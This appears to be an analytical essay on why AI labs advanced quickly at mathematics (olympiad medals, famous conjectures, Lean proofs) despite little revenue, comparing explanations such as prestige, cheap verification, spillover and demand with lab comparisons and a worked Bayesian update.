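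In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's main goal. He says some mathematicians want understanding because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems because it helps them understand. He puts himself nearer the first group and doesn't want to tell its members that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free, early access to some of its models but says it has never paid him.

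Proofs and Prompts published two other replies together in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they didn't fully understand, and that AI will force them to decide what is worth understanding. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, thinks it was naive to expect companies with commercial objectives to share mathematicians' aims. He adds that universities spent decades rewarding mathematicians for the number of papers they published, so it is strange to blame machines for being good at producing them.

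Doğan's second point also applies to motives. Mathematicians have long pursued famous problems partly for prestige, and many of the researchers who built these systems come from the same culture. They already thought problems like the Riemann hypothesis were worth solving, regardless of commercial demand.

### Fame as an aim or a by-product

In 2026, a mathematician commenting on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus argued that nobody outside the field wants pure mathematics but everyone thinks it takes enormous intelligence, which makes it a "perfect advertising subject". This explains well why mathematics would work as advertising, but it doesn't show that anyone chose it for that reason. Prestige is an easy motive to allege once a company is famous for something, and people could have said much the same about medicine if AI had cured a rare disease first.

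A lab may also have become famous for mathematics without trying to. OpenAI says that the speed of its new model's progress surprised its mathematicians. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) says that the mathematical abilities behind that summer's results emerged as models became more capable in general, and that nobody explicitly designed or planned them.

The by-product explanation fits some research results better than it fits the olympiad results. OpenAI found the unit distance result during a routine evaluation, and didn't expect to solve any Millennium problems when it began. But Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for mathematics alone, and OpenAI's team set out to win a medal that the company had mentioned to investors four years earlier.

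The way labs report failures may also suggest their motives. Someone measuring a model needs to know how many problems it failed to solve, while an advertiser would rather omit that number. When OpenAI published ten solutions in August 2026, shortly after Anthropic had announced its own results in cryptography, Willison (2026) wrote that it was OpenAI's "turn to flex" and noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried. That omission looked like advertising, but in October OpenAI reported a total of about 4,000, which looked more like measurement.

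The strongest evidence that labs sought prestige is that the 2021 slides predate the success and that OpenAI sought attention even though this upset the IMO's coordinators. Together these make it likely that prestige was one of OpenAI's motives, but they don't show that it mattered more than the hope of better general reasoning. A gold medal was a sensible goal for a company that wanted both. There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, which waited for the IMO to confirm its score in 2025 but also publicized its results widely.

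### Is prestige a kind of demand?

A defender of the demand-driven explanation could say that prestige reflects demand from investors, because they pay for shares in companies that look likely to succeed and a gold medal makes a company look more likely to succeed. Harmonic's valuation rose by about two-thirds in the four months around its own olympiad result, although the company also raised $120 million and may have made progress in other ways.

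For Harmonic's investors, though, this mostly amounts to expected revenue, because the company did little except mathematics. OpenAI's investors were buying a share of future sales of general AI, and another difficult, widely respected achievement might have impressed them just as much.

If researchers accept lower pay because they can work on famous problems, mathematics is part of their wages and the lab is the buyer. Customers ultimately cover those wages when they pay for ChatGPT, just as a law firm's clients pay for the marble in its lobby. The marble may even help win clients, but it would be odd to say that people seeking legal advice demand marble, or to predict from their legal problems that the firm would choose it over oak.

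Prestige is therefore an alternative to demand as an explanation for why labs chose mathematics, even though they hoped it would bring in money and needed money to pursue it. The two explanations would be closer if investors had asked OpenAI specifically for mathematics, but Huang's story suggests that the idea came from Altman. When she saw the slide, she thought a gold medal seemed "really far away".

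## Which comparisons can tell the explanations apart?

Any of the motives discussed so far could have led a lab to train models on proofs. To tell these motives apart, we need comparisons where they predict different results, such as one between a lab that wanted publicity and a lab that sold mainly to businesses. These comparisons are strong evidence against current revenue as the main cause of progress in mathematics. They also suggest that ease of verification helped determine which mathematical skills improved first. They are much less useful for separating spillover from prestige.

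| Explanation | Within mathematics | Games | Between labs | After the 2025 gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current revenue | No part improves quickly | Slow progress | Every lab neglects mathematics until it sells | Little effort until sales appear |
| Derived demand | Parts that help with paid work improve first | Little effort | Labs that sell code train hard on mathematics | Effort lasts while products benefit |
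| Cheap verification | Proving improves before posing and explaining | Fast progress | Any lab that tries improves quickly | Progress continues wherever a program can check results |
| Spillover | Widely useful skills, such as long arguments, improve first | Effort only if the methods are reusable | Labs that want general reasoning lead | Effort lasts while the lessons carry over |
| Prestige and showcasing | Famous problems come first | Effort until a machine beats the champion | Labs that want publicity lead | Effort moves to harder trophies |

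The table leaves out expected revenue, which could fit almost any of these results depending on what a lab expected to sell.

### Geometry and combinatorics

Revenue can't explain why AI was much better at olympiad geometry than at olympiad combinatorics, because nobody pays for either. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind missed only combinatorics problems. In 2025, the one problem that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both missed, problem six, was also combinatorics.

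Prestige can't explain the gap either. Google DeepMind was one point short of gold in 2024, so it had a strong reason to want a combinatorics solution. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's team used a lot of computing power on problem six, but the model responded that it had no answer.

Lean may be part of the reason for the 2024 result. One of that year's combinatorics problems was about a snail crossing a board with hidden monsters, which is harder to express in Lean than an equation. But OpenAI's model wrote in prose and still failed problem six a year later. Alexander Wei thought models were good at problems that take many small steps and worse at those that need a leap of insight. He doubted he could have solved problem six himself, even with months to think and a big hint.

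The gap probably arose because some problems were harder for models, rather than because there was less demand for solving them. It also closed quickly, although no market for combinatorics had appeared. By July 2026, two companies had perfect olympiad scores, and OpenAI had disproved Erdős's conjecture in combinatorial geometry.

### Solving problems and the rest of mathematics

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians pose questions, build theories and explain results. These other activities earn about as little, but they are much harder to check.

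In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that the theorem he considers his second-best result was "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book. Lean could have checked a formal proof of the theorem, but not whether the definitions were good.

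Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, distinguishes between a project's explicit goal, such as proving a conjecture, and its implicit goals, which include explaining why the result is true and making the authors and their readers better at solving problems. People tend to achieve the implicit goals along the way, so mathematicians never had to list them, but an AI can achieve the explicit goal without achieving the implicit ones.

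Posing good questions may matter even more. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) argues that mathematics is great because of its questions. In 2025, Brown called posing new questions the next hurdle and pointed out that mathematicians must do a lot of work to create even a single IMO question.

Models have made some progress on choosing what to prove. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. The employee told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros lie on the line the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Nobody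 had asked for this result, so Claude deserves some credit for recognizing a worthwhile target. But mathematicians had been raising that percentage for decades, so Claude hadn't posed a new question.

There is less evidence that models can build theories. Anthropic also had Claude write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. In 11 days, dozens of agents defined concepts and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. But they were following a published version of Wiles's argument, so they were rebuilding in Lean a theory that people had already invented.

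Explaining lags furthest behind, at least for the hardest results. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it. The institute considers a computer check insufficient under its rules.

Ease of verification predicts this order best, because a program can check a proof but not whether a question is interesting or an explanation is clear. Prestige also predicts that proofs come first. Bessis jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules "definitions are worth zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. A company that wanted mathematicians' respect would have had the same incentive to prove hard theorems.

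Derived demand is a weaker explanation. Customers ask ChatGPT for tutoring far more often than for new proofs, but explaining algebra to a student is very different from explaining 17 million lines of Lean, and models may already explain algebra well enough to satisfy most customers.

### Chess, Go, poker and Diplomacy

AI advanced quickly in games, without paying customers, long before it did so in mathematics. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Neither company was trying to build a business selling chess or Go. Both games are counterexamples to the claim that AI never advances quickly without paying customers.

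Games fit easy verification and prestige equally well, since a program can check who won and newspapers report when a champion loses. But systems for games with a clear winner can still take years to build, as did the poker and Diplomacy systems that Brown and Alexander Wei had worked on. Players of Diplomacy, a board game, negotiate alliances in ordinary language. It is hard to check whether a message to an ally is a good one, which could explain the time Diplomacy took. That wouldn't explain why poker took years, since every hand has a definite result. The olympiad project was quicker because it started from a general model.

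Research on games contributed substantially to AI mathematics through its learning methods. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Google DeepMind adapted the learning method of AlphaZero, its later system for chess and Go, to build AlphaProof. Someone who judged the Go project in 2016 by its sales, or by whether AlphaGo could do anything else, would have missed its main benefit to mathematics.

By 2024 the labs were competing over olympiad problems, even though chess was at least as easy to check as mathematics. Easy verification can't explain that choice, but prestige and spillover both can. A machine beating people at chess stopped being news decades ago, and chess gives a model less practice in the kind of written argument it needs for other work.

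An example from chess helps separate the effect of a lab's attention from the effects of revenue and verification. OpenAI's models got much better at chess between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. Karpathy (2026) says in *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* that someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to GPT-4's training data, though many people put the improvement down to general progress. He was recalling something he had read online, so the details may be wrong.

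If he is right, chess did not become easier to check between the two models, and there is no sign that customers began paying for it. Someone decided to include more chess, but the reason isn't clear from the story. That person might have loved chess or expected it to improve the model's planning.

The chess case is also a reason to be cautious about the idea that mathematical ability simply emerged as models became more capable. Outsiders thought chess ability had emerged that way, and they could easily have missed a decision to add more mathematics.

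### Anthropic, which sold to businesses

Anthropic provides the best comparison between labs because it said at the time that it was prioritizing customers over competitions. In February 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) said that the company had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus to tasks that better reflected how businesses use language models.

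According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first overall at release with an OpenAI model from December 2024. It scored slightly higher than the OpenAI model on difficult science questions (79% to 77%) but much lower on a mock AIME (58% to 73%).

The pattern held across several Claude models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for combinations of test scores that explain most of the differences between models. The first combination weights all the tests positively and accounts for about half of the variation. The second is high for models that are good at working as agents but poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five models on this second measure were all Claudes, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches what Anthropic said it was doing.

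Anthropic cared more about business customers, put less into contest mathematics, and got a model that was worse at it. This is the best evidence for a demand-driven explanation, but it counts against derived demand. Anthropic's customers wanted code, so if contest mathematics had been an efficient way to improve code, Anthropic should have wanted more of it. Instead, the company seems to have thought the two competed for its effort.

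Anthropic's models caught up in 2026. The USAMO scores below come from R&D World, which reproduces Anthropic's own comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives most of the scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The last Tier 4 score comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME | 58% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% (December 2024 model) |
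| USAMO 2026 | 42.3% (Opus 4.6) | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026 | 97.6% (Mythos Preview) | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 88% (Fable 5) | about 75% (GPT-5.5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | — | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Opus 4.6 scored 53 points below GPT-5.4 on the USAMO but about 4 points below it on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Opus 4.6's score on an index of mathematics tests was within a point of its general level. Its weakness in mathematics may therefore have been mostly in writing proofs.

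Anthropic hasn't explained what changed. Mythos Preview was also far better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, so general progress may explain much of the gain in mathematics. Anthropic's skill at code may also have become more useful as mathematics moved into Lean, because a Lean proof is a computer program. The Fermat proof is 13 million lines long, and Anthropic reports that writing Lean seems to help Claude find new results too. If so, demand for code helped advance AI mathematics, even though the customers paying for code hadn't asked for mathematics.

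Some of Anthropic's mathematics was cheap. Claude used 31 million tokens to find the result about the zeros and about six billion for the Fermat proof. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million tokens, that would be $1,550 and about $300,000, though Anthropic's real costs may differ. Anthropic also spent $100,000 on tokens to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, according to Willison. These figures exclude training and the pay of the company's mathematicians.

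The two companies still have different strengths. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. But putting business customers first had delayed Anthropic's progress in mathematics by perhaps a year. If current revenue were the main influence on progress, the delay should have been much longer, because the market for theorems had hardly grown.

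### DeepSeek and ByteDance

The Chinese labs DeepSeek and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, are harder to interpret. Both built systems for writing proofs, but neither was known for selling them, so current revenue explains their work poorly. Neither has published its total spending on mathematics.

DeepSeek's early interest in mathematics, which had produced GRPO, did not give its general model a clear lead in mathematics. Its January 2025 model scored 53% on Epoch AI's mock AIME, below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but scored 2 points higher than Claude on MATH's hardest problems. DeepSeek had put more public effort into mathematics than Anthropic had, but Claude was the stronger model overall, which may have offset DeepSeek's extra effort.

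DeepSeek publishes its methods and lets anyone download its models, which gives it a reason to want other researchers' respect. This fits the prestige explanation. But GRPO, its training method, was also useful well beyond mathematics, which fits the spillover explanation. There is too little public evidence about ByteDance to favor either explanation.

### After the gold medals

The labs stayed interested in mathematics after July 2025, which suggests they wanted more than a gold medal. A few weeks after the contest, Alexander Wei of OpenAI's team said the frontier had moved from timed competitions to problems that take much longer to solve. He thought the Millennium problems were still very far away.

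The famous problems that AI solved became much harder in 2026. OpenAI's unit distance result came in May, and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July. That conjecture, about when polynomial functions can be reversed, goes back to work by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939 (Fortune, 2026). Alpöge announced the result in a tweet during the World Cup final, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture followed by early December.

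The prestige explanation predicts this sequence well, but a lab trying to measure or improve general reasoning would also have needed harder problems once its models neared full marks on FrontierMath.

The timing of some projects seems to reflect competition more than research planning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Tao complains that a mere rumor about someone's work can now set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. He also says that people are using up good open problems faster than they can be replaced. As the famous problems run out, we should expect labs to cut back on mathematics if they mainly want prestige, but to switch to the remaining problems if they mainly want better reasoning.

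Some of the work since 2025 already goes beyond results that win prestige. Most people will never hear of most of OpenAI's October results. On November 20, Williams reports, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, although OpenAI had already received most of the fame for solving it.

Meanwhile, new companies kept entering the olympiad. Xiaohongshu entered for the first time in 2026. InternetUA reports that Huawei credited its perfect score to Celia, which is also the name of its phone assistant, and praised Celia's "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities". Few people need a phone that can solve olympiad problems, so this looks like benchmark showcasing.

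Mathematicians also used AI more after the models improved. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics papers that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too unreliable but began trying it after the olympiad results, so in their case the capability created the demand. Some of this use is free, so even now not all of it brings in revenue.

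### How much should mathematics change someone's mind?

Suppose someone is 70% confident that current revenue is the main influence on how quickly AI improves at different tasks. They might think that if this were true, mathematics would have had a 20% chance of improving as fast as it did without revenue, and that if it were false, the chance would have been 60%. These numbers are only illustrations. Bayes' rule says how the evidence should change their confidence:

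odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

The initial odds are 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. Multiplying by 0.20 ÷ 0.60 gives odds of about 0.78, so the person's probability should fall from 70% to 44%.

The answer depends heavily on the claim. Each row below starts with a 70% probability that the claim is true and keeps the chance of fast progress at 60% if it is false.

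| Claim | Chance of fast progress if true | Confidence afterward |
|---|---|---|
| AI never improves quickly without current revenue | 1% | 4% |
| Current revenue is the main influence | 20% | 44% |
| Demand, including derived demand, is the main influence | 45% | 64% |

The Anthropic comparison should restore a little of the person's confidence in the revenue claim. If a lab that sells to businesses had a 75% chance of neglecting contest mathematics under that claim and a 50% chance otherwise, their confidence would rise from 44% to 54%.

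It also matters how the person came to consider mathematics, since people discuss it as a test case partly because it looks like an exception. Suppose the person looked through ten fields without revenue and picked one that had improved quickly. If the revenue claim were true and each field independently had a 20% chance of improving quickly, the chance of finding at least one that had would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the claim were false, the chance would be almost 100%. Finding an exception would then lower the person's confidence in the claim only from 70% to 68%.

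Mathematics was one of the most prominent subjects in AI research, so nobody had to search very hard for it, but it was not a random choice. A reasonable update is probably between these two results, and nearer to 44% for someone who would have named mathematics as a test before 2024.

### Motives that coincide

The main difficulty with all these comparisons is that one project can serve every motive at once. A correct proof of a famous conjecture brings publicity, tests the model's reasoning and may lead to better training methods. Easy verification helps with all three, because a lab that wants publicity needs people to believe its result, and a lab that wants better reasoning needs to know when the model is wrong.

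Mathematics may also have attracted the labs only because it offered both easy checking and fame. Comparing decimals is easy to check but brings no fame, while a great novel would bring fame but no program can recognize one. If the labs needed both, it makes little sense to ask which motive was responsible.

The labs are also not independent. Researchers move between them, and other developers can copy a method such as GRPO once it is public. Fast progress at five labs is therefore much weaker evidence than five separate discoveries would be. Anthropic's later success may have come partly from seeing what OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already achieved.

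Anthropic may have given contests less attention in early 2025 not only because its customers didn't care about them, but also because it had fewer researchers or less computing power than other labs. Public test scores can't settle this, since they measure how good a model is, not how much a lab spent on improving its mathematics.

Internal records from before the medals would be much better evidence. A budget request that mentioned gains on other tasks would support the spillover explanation, while one that mentioned headlines and investors would support the prestige one.
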